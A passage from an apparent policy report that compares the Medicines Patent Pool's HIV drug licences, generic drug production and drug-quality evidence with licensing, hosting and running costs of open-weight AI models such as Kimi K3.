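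Several clauses are meant to prevent diversion, the resale of cheap tablets in richer markets. The tablets must look different from ViiV's, and ViiV and the Pool must approve their colour and shape before the company can sell any. The packaging must state in bold type that the Pool licensed the product and that any other use is unauthorised. The company may not sell to a buyer if it should reasonably suspect that the buyer will resell the tablets where the licence does not allow it. It must report its sales every quarter by country, month and purchaser. Twice a year, an accountant can inspect its records and compare the raw materials it made or imported with the tablets it sold, which could reveal that a batch had been diverted.

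These diversion rules mainly protect ViiV's sales, not patients. But they give the company a commercial reason to pay for checking the records, which also show where the tablets went.

A company that breaks an ordinary term has 60 days to fix the breach. The Pool can end the licence immediately for repeated breaches or for diversion. A company that leaves voluntarily can normally sell its remaining stock, but one that loses its licence for diversion or missing approvals has no right to do so. ViiV can enforce the contract in the English courts even though it is not a party. The contract does not show how often the Pool has used its powers against licensees.

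These conditions depend on the patents. The contract does not restrict what a company does in a listed country where ViiV has no patent in force, and it expires with the last patent. After that, only regulators and buyers can insist on quality.

### The countries left out

ViiV has to agree to the list of countries. The contract lists patents in excluded low- and middle-income countries, including Brazil, China, Colombia, Mexico, Thailand and Turkey. In November 2020, more than six years after the first licence, ViiV and the Pool added Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Malaysia, as they announced in *ViiV Healthcare and the Medicines Patent Pool expand access to dolutegravir-based regimens* (2020). These four countries have a separate agreement, the Medicines Patent Pool's *ViiV DTG UMIC Executed Head Licence* (2020), which covers only the public sector. The main HIV tablet reaches more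 countries than the two licences cover, presumably because some countries have no patent blocking it.

Critics objected to these limits from the start. The *Analysis of ViiV MPP License* (2014) argued that the public-market rule left ViiV without competition in the more lucrative private sector of royalty countries.

Versaevel and colleagues are more favourable to the Pool, but their account helps explain its limits. They describe its licences as covering countries where the originator is typically not active, so the company gives up little by agreeing. In their economic model of the Pool, a patent holder joins only if it earns at least as much as it would by licensing its technology alone. If real companies behave like this, a voluntary pool will tend to leave out the originator's better customers. Brazil and Thailand, which had both issued compulsory licences for earlier HIV drugs, were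 among the countries left out.

Safety does not explain these exclusions, because every licensee has to meet the same quality rules, and a factory good enough to supply South Africa would be good enough to supply Colombia. A government offered AI models on safety conditions could reasonably ask that the rules for running the model safely be kept separate from any list of countries, and that the list have its own justification. During the June cut-off, the US government gave a security reason for a rule that depended on nationality.

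### Tiered release

The Centre for Future Generations would keep most models open and limit riskier ones to vetted downloads or use in a closed environment. *Beyond the Binary* adds that a developer should not release a model at all if none of these options is safe. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave most of the world without access to some models.

They leave the thresholds for government AI safety institutes to set, partly through "safety cases", which combine a precise claim about a system with the evidence and reasoning for it. They don't expect developers to withdraw models that are already public, and think many of these would count as low-risk. They also admit that developers would have to pay for vetting applicants and running closed environments.

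The proposal for vetted access refers to "credentialed researchers", so it would suit a university laboratory better than a finance ministry that wants to use a model to run its tax office. To meet the demand for sovereign AI, a tiered scheme would need a level for institutions that want to use a model in production. In return, those institutions might have to make promises like the ones in the drug licence.

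Developers might also build conditions into the model file. *Beyond the Binary* describes two attempts. Tampering Attack Resistance trains a model so that its safeguards are hard to remove, and Deep-Lock encrypts the weights so that only someone with the key can modify the model. If either worked reliably, developers would depend less on strangers' promises to follow the licence. Özcan and colleagues call both approaches early-stage.

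Chinese scholars are discussing tiers too. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a plan that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a meeting held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits. By late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public. The plan is not law, though the draft export controls of October follow a similar pattern.

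Özcan and colleagues sort models by how much harm they could do, while Chen sorts them mostly by how much they matter to China. Under Chen's plan, a model trained on sensitive state data might have to stay in China even if it would be harmless abroad, and a weaker model that was unusually good at chemistry might count as general-purpose. Another Chinese scholar, Huang Li, comes closer to the European proposal. Huang wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

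The United States has ended up with something close to the reverse. Its safety review excludes open-weight models, according to クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a Japanese technology column. The review therefore covers closed models, which their owners can still change or switch off, but not the models that nobody can take back. The government had not published its framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, says it remains unclear which models the framework covers. An earlier rule had the same gap. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. It dropped the whole rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling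 published weights.

### What AI licences ask for

Some developers forbid particular uses. Meta bans military use of Llama, and the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibits harassment and other abuse. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, requires users to obey the law, including trade rules, and to display its name.

Moonshot AI forbids almost nothing in its licence for Kimi K3. Anyone may use, alter and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice and comply with the law. The other conditions apply only to large businesses. A company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or brings in more than $20 million a month, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. A company that offers the model to others as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. People who use the model internally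 or through Moonshot's certified partners need no agreement. Moonshot offers no warranty and accepts no liability.

The hosting clause is new, as the licence for Kimi K2, in July 2025, added only the requirement to display the name (Willison, 2026). Interconnected's *Kimi’s Tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot seems to want revenue, since it asked for as much as 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. The companies were still in talks and had not yet reached an agreement. A 30% share would be three times the highest royalty on generic dolutegravir, although a host, unlike a drug company, has no manufacturing costs.

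Moonshot's public K3 licence does not require hosts to test the model, keep its safeguards switched on or report misuse. It has the equivalent of a drug licence's terms for identifying and charging the producer, but not of the terms that protect patients.

### Whether the conditions bind

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use. Some had suspended accounts, which works only when the user depends on the developer's service. People had openly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its licence forbids, and no developer sued them. Instead, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites offering such images.

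They attribute this to a weak legal case rather than to cost, since the developers include some of the world's richest companies. A traditional software licence depends on copyright, and courts may well treat model weights as purely functional and therefore outside copyright. If so, a developer has only a contract, which at most binds the person who agreed to it. Suppose a developer publishes weights on condition that nobody uses them for surveillance, and someone who accepted that condition passes a copy to a police contractor. The contract would not bind the contractor, who never agreed to it.

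Anyone who makes dolutegravir without permission in a country where ViiV holds a valid patent infringes it, even if they never signed a contract. The Pool can insist on insurance, quarterly reports and two approvals because a producer that refuses has no lawful way to sell the drug there. But a developer that has already published its weights can withhold little from users who reject its terms, beyond support, legal certainty and perhaps early access to the next model.

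Henderson and Lemley don't regret all of this, because terms of use can also deter honest research and stop competitors from building on a model. They would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid. California has combined legislation with licence terms. Its AI Transparency Act requires large developers to put hidden markers in the content their systems generate, and to require licensees by contract to keep that ability in place. A developer that discovers a licensee has removed it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The law gives the contract some of the backing that a patent gives the Pool. But the developer can't act until it discovers the removal, and it can't delete the licensee's copy.

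A case from March 2026 shows that even a rich and visible company can break a licence without the model's developer noticing. The coding company Cursor, valued at $29.3 billion, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours an outside developer intercepted the product's traffic and found the Kimi name in it, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Moonshot at first raised a possible breach, because the licence required companies of Cursor's size to display the Kimi name. It later said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind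 the final model had gone into the Kimi base, eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports.

Moonshot learned of this by luck, and the product had many users looking at it. Moonshot would be much less likely to hear about a fine-tuned model on a private server. Once the name came out, though, there was a company to talk to and a host with a contract.

### Hosting companies as licensees

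A hosting company is the closest AI equivalent of a licensed generic producer, because it is identifiable and has data centres and customers it could lose. A site such as Hugging Face distributes the weights but usually doesn't see how people use them. The table compares the drug licensee with a large company hosting Kimi K3 and with someone who downloads the weights. The column for hosts is based on the public licence, and the separate agreements may contain more conditions.

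| Condition | Dolutegravir licensee | Large host of Kimi K3 | Person who downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the rights holder | Yes, by name | Yes, if it signs the agreement | Usually not |
| Approval before supply | Normally two kinds | None | None |
| Reports of harm | Every six months, urgent cases within 24 hours | None | None |
| Payment | 0% to 10% of net sales | Moonshot has sought up to 30% of revenue | None |
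| Insurance | At least $10 million | None | None |
| If the licence ends | Must stop selling where patents apply | Would have to stop hosting or risk a lawsuit | Still has the file |

A government or a developer could fill the empty cells in the middle column. Either could require a host to pass a common test before offering a model, keep certain filters running, report serious misuse within a day and suspend customers who break the rules. Hosts can already suspend customers. Databricks, which offers Kimi models to business customers, can immediately cut off any customer it reasonably suspects of breaking its terms.

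Such duties would reach many users of the largest models, because few organisations can afford to run a model with 2.8 trillion weights themselves. Outlook Business' *China’s Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* describes the big cloud providers as the main way for developers like Moonshot to reach business customers. Moonshot has also reportedly signed revenue-sharing deals with smaller hosts. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating with Moonshot, which suggests that a licence can influence a large company even when its legal basis is doubtful, since such a company would rather pay than risk a lawsuit or lose access to the next version.

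A revenue share would also give Moonshot a reason to find out who hosts its model, much as ViiV has a reason to audit generic producers. But it would give Moonshot no reason to care what the hosts' customers do, and might discourage it from asking, because Moonshot would lose money whenever a host suspended a customer. Governments or large buyers would probably have to impose safety duties.

The bigger difficulty is that a determined attacker can avoid hosts. The K3 licence exempts internal use, which covers a criminal group running the model for itself. The group could rent the hardware. At GMI Cloud's prices, a machine able to run the older Kimi K2.6 costs $384 a day, and a company that rents out bare machines doesn't necessarily know which model its customer has loaded. Smaller models don't need a rented machine. Hosts in countries without these rules could also take customers from hosts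 that comply.

Duties on hosts would therefore do more to prevent careless or casual harm than to prevent planned attacks. They would still help a hospital or school that buys access from a host and wants to know that it is getting the model somebody tested.

In the summer of 2026, the US government was reportedly weighing a blunter measure, an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. A host would then be liable because of where a model came from, however carefully the host ran it. Under ViiV's licence, by contrast, a factory in India is judged by its approvals and conduct.

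Governments that want sovereign AI have another reason to be wary of conditional licences. The Pool can enforce its conditions because it can end the licence, and these governments want models that no foreign supplier can take away. Cheung and Wang compare China's new World AI Cooperation Organization with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up more than a decade ago. Development finance is complicated to release, whereas the models are already in users' hands. A lender can withhold the next payment if a borrower breaks its promises, but a developer that has published its weights can withhold only its next model.

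A country could get round this by hosting the model itself and accepting the duties under its own law. Breaking them would then bring penalties but not the loss of the model. However, the government would be judging its own compliance. The Pool's contract avoids this problem by requiring state-owned drug makers to get approval from the WHO or a stringent foreign regulator as well as from their own. A national AI host would need a similar outside tester.

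## Whether a right to copy brings the ability to produce

Conditions on a licence matter only if someone can use the licence, and the value of a legal right to copy depended a great deal on the product. Factories in India and Brazil successfully copied HIV drugs, but CSIS cites the flu drug Tamiflu and the Covid-19 vaccines as products that a licence alone does not help a country make.

### From simple tablets to Tamiflu

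Most of the HIV drugs in those disputes were small molecules that factories pressed into tablets. A skilled chemist could find a way to make the molecule, and a bioequivalence test could then confirm that the copy matched the original. The patent was the main barrier to production in such cases, as with didanosine in Thailand.

Tamiflu was harder to produce. In 2005 governments feared an H5N1 bird flu pandemic and rushed to stockpile the drug, which only the Swiss company Roche made. The World Health Organization estimated that Roche, at its capacity then, would need a decade to make enough for a fifth of the world's people, according to *Influenza Antiviral Drugs and Patent Law Issues* (Yeh, 2007), a report for the US Congress. Roche said that production took ten main steps, and six to eight months from raw materials to capsule. Some of this difficulty was real, because Roche's method uses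 azides, compounds that are unstable when heated and hard to handle safely in bulk. Chemists have since found more than 70 other methods, but manufacturers still relied on Roche's in 2021, according to *The aminoshikimic acid pathway in bacteria as source of precursors*.

Generic producers thought Roche was exaggerating how hard Tamiflu was to make. *Roche is Under Pressure Over Its Antiviral Drug Tamiflu* reported that Cipla's officials said they had reverse-engineered the drug. Taiwan's government said its version was 99% similar to Tamiflu, and its premier hoped to start production within weeks (Taipei Times, 2005). In *Roche Seeks Deals On Bird Flu Drug As Compulsory Licenses Loom* (Gerhardsen, 2005), the head of Roche's pandemic task force said compulsory licences did not worry him much because new producers would take so long to get started.

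Both sides had an interest in their own estimates, and nobody really tested them. Taiwan issued a compulsory licence on 25 November 2005, but it could use the copies only after using up Roche's supply, according to TIPLO's *TIPO Granted The World’s First Compulsory Licensing on Tamiflu* (2005). In 2006 Roche signed agreements with more than 15 outside contractors in ten countries. Other factories could evidently do the work, at least with Roche's cooperation, which it offered only under pressure from governments. A compulsory licence could not have transferred Roche's know-how, but the prospect of one may have helped persuade Roche to share it.

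### Ingredients from abroad

Anyone who made Tamiflu also needed its starting material, shikimic acid, which producers extracted from the cooking spice star anise. The right kind of star anise grew only in a few mountainous Chinese provinces, and Roche reportedly bought 90% of the wild crop (Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, 2006). The Indian company Ranbaxy said it had arranged its own supply. Taiwan had bought three tonnes of the acid, enough to treat 2.3 million people at about 1.3 grams each. At that rate, treating a fifth of the world would have taken about 1,700 tonnes.

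Roche got round the shortage by altering *E. coli* bacteria to make the acid by fermentation, which soon became the company's main source of it. A rival would not have learned how to do this from a licence on the Tamiflu patent.

Ordinary medicines have a milder version of the same problem. Many tablet factories buy the active ingredient as a powder, often from India or China, then mix it, press it into tablets and pack them. Even with a local factory and a valid licence, production stops if the powder doesn't arrive. In March 2020, when the Covid-19 epidemic disrupted Chinese suppliers, India restricted exports of 26 active ingredients and medicines made from them, including paracetamol. Countries whose factories only turned the powder into tablets could do little about it.

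Africa remains especially exposed because it imports 90% of its medicines and 99% of its vaccines, according to Health-e News' *mRNA technology transfer programme reaches key milestone*. In October 2026 South Africa opened a public facility in Pretoria where local companies can scale up laboratory processes for industrial production, including processes for making their own active ingredients, according to Xinhua's *South Africa launches biomanufacturing facility to bolster health sovereignty* (2026). It will take some time to learn whether those ingredients are cheap enough to replace the imports.

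### The mRNA hub in South Africa

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions, wrapped in tiny particles of fat, that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus. In 2021 Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna declined a request from the World Health Organization (WHO) to share their technology, according to The Express Tribune's *In world first, South Africa's Afrigen makes mRNA Covid vaccine*. The WHO and the Medicines Patent Pool then chose a South African group to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach other producers how to make it. Afrigen, a Cape Town biotechnology company, developed the vaccine.

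Patents were not much of an obstacle at that point. Moderna had promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, and the genetic sequence of its vaccine was public (Meyer, 2022, *Moderna wouldn't share its vaccine technology*). The hub is therefore one of the best historical tests of what a producer can do with legal freedom and a published sequence but no help from the originator.

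Health Policy Watch's *WHO’s mRNA Vaccine Hub Faces ‘Uncertainty and Structural Weaknesses’* reports that Afrigen needed only two months to develop a vaccine. By February 2022, Afrigen had made its first tiny batches, and its chief executive, Petro Terblanche, thought it could have material for human trials by November.

But Afrigen did not get its certificate of good manufacturing practice until May 2026, and the certificate covers only products for early clinical trials (Cullinan 2026, *‘Failure was Never an Option’*). Before that, Afrigen had to design a manufacturing process and 14 methods of testing the product. It also showed that the vaccine was safe and produced an immune response in animals, including monkeys. The Medicines Patent Pool has since discontinued the vaccine's clinical development, so no patient will receive it. By then there was little demand for another Covid-19 vaccine.

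Afrigen also had a problem that makers of simple tablets mostly avoid. It had set out to replicate Moderna's vaccine but could not tell whether it had succeeded. Terblanche said in Health Policy Watch's *Has South Africa Made Moderna’s Vaccine?* that Afrigen's vaccine might get through trials quickly if it matched Moderna's but would need longer trials if it didn't. Moderna could probably have helped settle the question with its production records and samples.

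The programme has continued beyond its first product. Fourteen partner companies in other countries are learning the technology, and some want to use it against dengue, cancer or foot-and-mouth disease in cattle. By October 2026 the hub had completed four demonstrations of how to transfer the process and planned three more by the end of the year. Biovac, the South African group's vaccine producer, was still scaling the process up. The Medicines Patent Pool (2025) hoped that at least ten countries would end up with lasting capacity, and with as many as 1.9 billion doses ready for a pandemic. The partners' products will probably cost more than those of the big companies, so meeting these goals depends on governments being willing to buy them. Some companies in an earlier flu vaccine programme later shut down production.

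Two other vaccines suggest that copying is easier when the developer is willing to share the technology or when the technology is older. Biovac is testing a cholera vaccine based on technology that the International Vaccine Institute in South Korea provided. If regulators approve it, Biovac hopes to start production by late 2028, and it would be only the second vaccine made from start to finish in Africa, according to *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* (Imray, 2026). In December 2021, India authorised Corbevax, a Covid-19 vaccine that its Texan developers offered free of patents. They had chosen an older technology because they thought mRNA could not reach the scale that poorer countries urgently needed.

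A country that wanted mRNA vaccines in 2021 therefore gained very little from being allowed to copy them, at least during the pandemic. But South Africa now has people who know how to make them, after five years and a good deal of donor funding.

### What a download gives, and what it leaves out

Downloaded weights seem to give their recipient more than Afrigen had. The copy is exact, needs no reverse engineering, and works as soon as someone loads it onto a suitable machine. The equivalent for Afrigen would have been something like a finished vaccine that it could duplicate for free.

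But having the files does not give anyone the knowledge to train the next model, partly because the engineers who know what went wrong in earlier attempts stay with the developer. Money is a barrier too. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading open-weight model at around $200 million, while donors had committed $117 million to the whole mRNA hub by 2024. The paper also cites DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for its R1 model, but that covers only the last stage of training, on top of a base model DeepSeek had already paid for.

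Adapting someone else's model is much cheaper. AfriqueQwen-14B, for example, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen with further training in 20 African languages. A research group in Montreal made it, under a Nigerian computer scientist, according to Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*. This work resembles what Biovac does for several of its vaccines, which is to carry out the final stages of production on material from elsewhere. It is useful, and people learn from it, but it does not replace the supplier. (The comparison is an inference; Rohozinski makes the broader point that "Hosting is not owning.")

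### What it costs to run a large model

While a model is running, its weights have to be in the computer's memory. The number of bytes they take up is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by the eight bits in a byte. For Kimi K3, that is 2,800 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400 billion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is a little bigger, at 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

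AfriqueQwen-14B has 14 billion weights, one two-hundredth as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3. At four bits each, they need 7 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming graphics card. Most models lose some quality when a user reduces their weights to four bits, but Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at that precision. At the more usual 16 bits, AfriqueQwen-14B needs 28 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can still handle.

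The server also needs memory to keep track of each user's text. Dugan (2026) estimates in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* that a request at the model's full length of a million tokens takes up about 15 gigabytes and a short one takes up about one. An eight-chip server could therefore handle about 40 of the longest requests at a time, or about 600 short ones.

Dugan's employer, DigitalOcean, rents out such chips for about $4.76 an hour each. Eight of them cost about $27,800 a month, or $334,000 a year, whether or not anyone is using the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for efficient service, which would cost about $2.7 million a year at the same price. The table compares these figures with the cost of running Apertus, the Swiss public model, at the $2 an hour that GMI Cloud charges for an older chip.

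| Model | Weights | Memory at four bits | Hardware | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen-14B | 14 billion | 7 GB | A gaming computer | None, if the user owns one |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 35 GB | One data-centre chip | About $17,500 |
| Kimi K3, minimum | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eight recent chips | About $334,000 |
| Kimi K3, recommended | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 64 or more recent chips | About $2.7 million |

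Most governments could find $334,000, but in a poor country the same money could buy a year of HIV treatment for more than 7,000 people at today's generic prices. A university department or a small charity would rarely have a reason to spend it. Dugan calculates that a heavy user would pay at most $750 a month to reach Kimi K3 through an online service, so a rented server breaks even only with about 40 such users. DigitalOcean sells both options, which makes the comparison a little more believable.

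Changing the model takes more hardware than running it. The four-bit format is meant for use, and further training needs higher precision. At 16 bits, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 5.6 terabytes. Some fine-tuning methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition. Even so, few organisations can exercise the right to alter the largest open models.

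The chips may also not be available at all. Rohozinski cites an estimate that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China another 15%. Even Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

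### The telecoms comparison

If the chips, the hosting and the next model all come from abroad, generic medicines may be the wrong precedent, and Sharma's comparison with Huawei's telecoms networks may fit better. She argues that Huawei's power came from being "the supplier everyone must return to", never from secret access to other countries' networks, and she notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state spying through a Huawei backdoor. She doesn't discuss medicines, but her argument can be used against the drug comparison, because a factory that has learned to make a tablet no longer needs the originator, whereas an AI user has to go back to the developer for each new model.

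Ethiopia is her main example. In 2006 the Chinese state-controlled company ZTE offered it $1.5 billion in credit for a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Ethiopia accepted because the deal left the state in control, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded enormous contracts without competition, taken on a decade of repayments and lost much of its bargaining power. It recovered some by splitting the next contract between ZTE and Huawei, also a Chinese company.

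Leaving such a supplier is expensive even for a rich country. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. The approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and after six years the work is still unfinished.

Sharma's second case is Malaysia, which in 2025 launched what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day, under pressure from the United States. Malaysia was free to download the weights, but it needed chips to run them, and its choice of chips involved both China and the United States. Sharma expects Chinese models and Chinese hardware to become more closely tied. In 2025 DeepSeek designed a data format for the coming generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's next major model working on the day of its release.

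The main reply is that countries can switch, and Sharma concedes a good part of it. Southeast Asia's regional models, such as SEA-LION, mix American and Chinese bases. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter is, in her words, "a shopper". Kotasthane and colleagues likewise recommend that India work with several families of models, avoid being locked into either the American or the Chinese one, and build up its own industrial data and fine-tuning skill.

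The adoption figures fit both sides' arguments. In a study that Kotasthane and colleagues cite, Chinese open models went from 1.2% of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, and developers have built more than 200,000 variants of Qwen. Much work now depends on Chinese weights. But the growth also shows how quickly users can switch to a better model, whereas replacing a telephone network takes more than a year.

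For now the reply seems stronger than the warning, as long as there is another good family of open weights to switch to. Switching models is still harder than switching between generic tablets. Regulators have already checked that the tablets are equivalent, but a ministry that changes models has to repeat its fine-tuning and tests. The supply of new weights may also shrink. Kotasthane and colleagues predicted in August 2026 that China would start restricting releases around late 2028, once its AI industry had consolidated and foreign users depended on it. China published its draft export controls two months later.

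### Few hosts or many laptops

Large models are expensive to run, which helps safety in one way because governments have only a few hosts to supervise. Similarly, mRNA medicines are harder to make than tablets, so there are far fewer factories to watch.

But an attacker can still rent the hardware, for about $900 a day at DigitalOcean's price. One who doesn't mind waiting may not need it. The model uses only about 104 billion of its weights, or 3.7%, for each token, so most of them can be kept in cheaper, slower memory. One user's plan, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, relies on second-hand servers of an earlier generation. In a Hugging Face discussion, another user priced a cluster of 16 small desktop machines at about $100,000, though he had not yet run Kimi K3 on it. Either setup would be far too slow for a national tax office but could be enough for one person.

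Small models can run without a host, so supervising hosts is useful only if dangerous models are too large to run without one. The size at which models become dangerous could fall as developers learn to get more ability out of fewer weights. Cheaper chips would have a similar effect by letting people run larger models themselves. Both changes would make sovereign AI more affordable for the countries that cannot pay $334,000 a year, but also harder to supervise.

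## What happened to drug quality when production spread

A factory able to copy a drug can still make it badly. The tablet may be badly designed, so that it releases its ingredient too slowly, or well designed but carelessly made. Regulators check the design with a bioequivalence trial and try to control manufacturing with rules for factories.

### How regulators test a copy

A bioequivalence trial usually involves a few dozen healthy volunteers. Each takes the original drug and the copy in random order, with enough time between them for the first to leave the body. Researchers take blood samples in the hours after each dose to work out the peak concentration of the active ingredient and the total amount that reached the blood. They then divide the copy's results by the original's.

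The copy passes if the 90% confidence interval for each ratio (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) lies entirely between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, because if a copy delivers 80% as much as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the copy.

Suppose a trial has 24 volunteers, and the drug's level in the same person varies by about 20% from one occasion to the next. The usual formula gives a margin of error of e^(1.717 × 0.198 × √(2/24)), or about 1.103, where 1.717 comes from a statistical table for a trial of this size and 0.198 is the 20% variation on a logarithmic scale. Researchers divide the measured ratio by this margin to get the bottom of the interval and multiply by it to get the top.

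- Copy A delivers 95% as much as the original on average. Its interval runs from 95 ÷ 1.103 = 86.1% to 95 × 1.103 = 104.8%, so it passes.
- Copy B delivers 88% on average. Its interval runs from 79.8% to 97.1%, so it fails, although 88% is well inside the limits.

If the maker of copy B repeated the trial with 48 volunteers and the average stayed at 88%, the interval would shrink to about 82% to 94% and the copy would pass. A failed trial therefore shows only that the difference could be too large, not that it is.

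The limits do not allow a tablet to contain 20% less drug, though people sometimes read them that way. A separate specification covers the content, and a copy whose true average was close to 80% of the original's would almost never pass. Scientists at the FDA, the US drug regulator, reported in 2009 that across 2,070 trials of copies approved over 12 years, the total amount reaching the blood differed from the original's by about 3.5% on average.

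### Why one good batch proves little

A company normally runs the trial once, with tablets from one batch. Whether the tablets sold five years later are as good depends on the factory. Good manufacturing practice rules require the factory to test incoming ingredients, clean equipment between products, follow a process it has shown to be repeatable, record each step as it happens, and investigate anything unusual before selling a batch.

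Tests on finished tablets can't replace these rules, because most tests destroy the tablet and a laboratory can check only a few. If 1% of a batch of a million tablets contain too little drug, patients will get 10,000 bad tablets, yet a random sample of 20 will include none of them about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Even a perfect check of one batch reveals little about the next, which may contain powder from another supplier.

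Ball (2025), a business professor who spent 11 years as a manager at FDA-regulated medical companies, argues in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* that the US generics market overlooks the distinction between a drug's design and how well it is made. Two factories can make equivalently designed drugs, one with trained staff and good materials and the other with worn equipment and careless suppliers. Since few buyers can tell the drugs apart, Ball says, companies compete on price alone and have a reason to cut corners.

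### Surveys of medicines on sale

The most quoted figure on drug quality in poorer countries comes from the WHO's *A study on the public health and socioeconomic impact* (2017), which combined 100 papers covering 48,218 samples of medicines from 88 countries. About 10.5% of the samples from low- and middle-income countries failed. The failures included both substandard medicines, which are authorised but fail their specification, and falsified ones, which misstate what they are or where they come from.

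That figure is an average of the samples researchers happened to test, not an estimate of the share of all medicines that are bad. About 77% of the samples came from surveys that did not choose them at random, and these failed less often than random samples, at 7.8% against 19.5%. Laboratories using high-performance liquid chromatography, which measures the ingredient precisely, failed 15.6% of samples, while those using a portable screening kit failed 5%.

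The WHO deliberately left intellectual property out of the study and did not compare copies with originals. Only 178 samples came from rich countries, too few for a useful comparison. According to Infection Control Today, the WHO has also said that the bad products reported to it were split almost evenly between generic and patented ones. This shows only that both are affected, because we don't know how much of each was on the market.

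*Nearly one in five essential medicines fail quality standards in Africa* (Rusatira, Dorado Novoa et al., 2026) combines 123 studies from 34 African countries and reports a higher figure. It focuses on medicines for mothers, babies, children and malaria. The table compares the two reviews by type of medicine.

| Medicines | Samples, WHO | Failed | Samples, Rusatira and colleagues | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
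| HIV | 1,018 | 4.2% | 3,293 | 0.5% |
| Malaria | 18,764 | 11.8% | 26,810 | 19.4% |
| Antibiotics | 12,375 | 7.2% | 3,217 | 15.7% |
| Drugs that stop bleeding after childbirth | Not separate | Not separate | 1,229 | 43.9% |
| All | 48,218 | 10.6% | 36,069 | 17.9% |

The overall rates in the two reviews are not really comparable, because the WHO pooled all the samples and Rusatira and colleagues weighted the studies statistically. Smaller studies in the second review also tended to report higher failure rates, which may mean researchers publish alarming results more readily. But the differences between medicines are large, and of the types in the table, HIV medicines have the lowest failure rate in both reviews.

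Most HIV medicines in Africa are generics, so copying cannot explain the pattern. Poor storage may explain part of it. Oxytocin, the main drug for bleeding after childbirth, breaks down in heat, so even a well-made batch can spoil in a warm warehouse.

### Why HIV medicines did well

In 2005 the WHO and national regulators collected 394 samples of HIV medicines in seven African countries and sent them to Switzerland's official laboratory. WHO (2007) reported that seven samples (1.8%) failed and that none had a defect that would put patients at serious risk. Two of the seven had inadequate labels and one had broken or chipped tablets. About 53% of the products were prequalified. The inspectors visited only official suppliers and clinics around capital cities, so the result doesn't cover street markets or remote districts.

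A later WHO survey tested 126 samples of prequalified HIV medicines in five African countries, and one (0.8%) failed. Eight Indian companies had made all 126 samples, according to QUAMED's *Survey of the quality of selected antiretroviral medicines*. QUAMED calls this result an improvement on the earlier 1.8%, but one failure is too few to show a trend, and the earlier survey included products without prequalification. *The quality of antiretroviral medicines*, a review of 19 surveys, reported a failure rate of 1.4% across 3,713 samples. One survey supplied 2,630 of those samples, and only three of the 19 chose outlets at random.

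These surveys have weaknesses, but their results are broadly consistent, and the originators' warnings about Indian HIV drugs look mostly wrong. It is harder to tell whether the drugs were good because of outside checks or whether the companies would have made good drugs anyway.

The best evidence comes from malaria medicines. *Survey of the quality of selected antimalarial medicines circulating in six countries* (Sabartova, Toumi and Ondari, 2011) covered 935 samples collected in Cameroon, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania in 2008. Laboratories fully tested 267 of them, and 28.5% failed, including 11.6% with extreme faults, such as an active ingredient at least 20% above or below the labelled amount. Fewer than 4% of the prequalified products failed, although they were collected in the same six countries.

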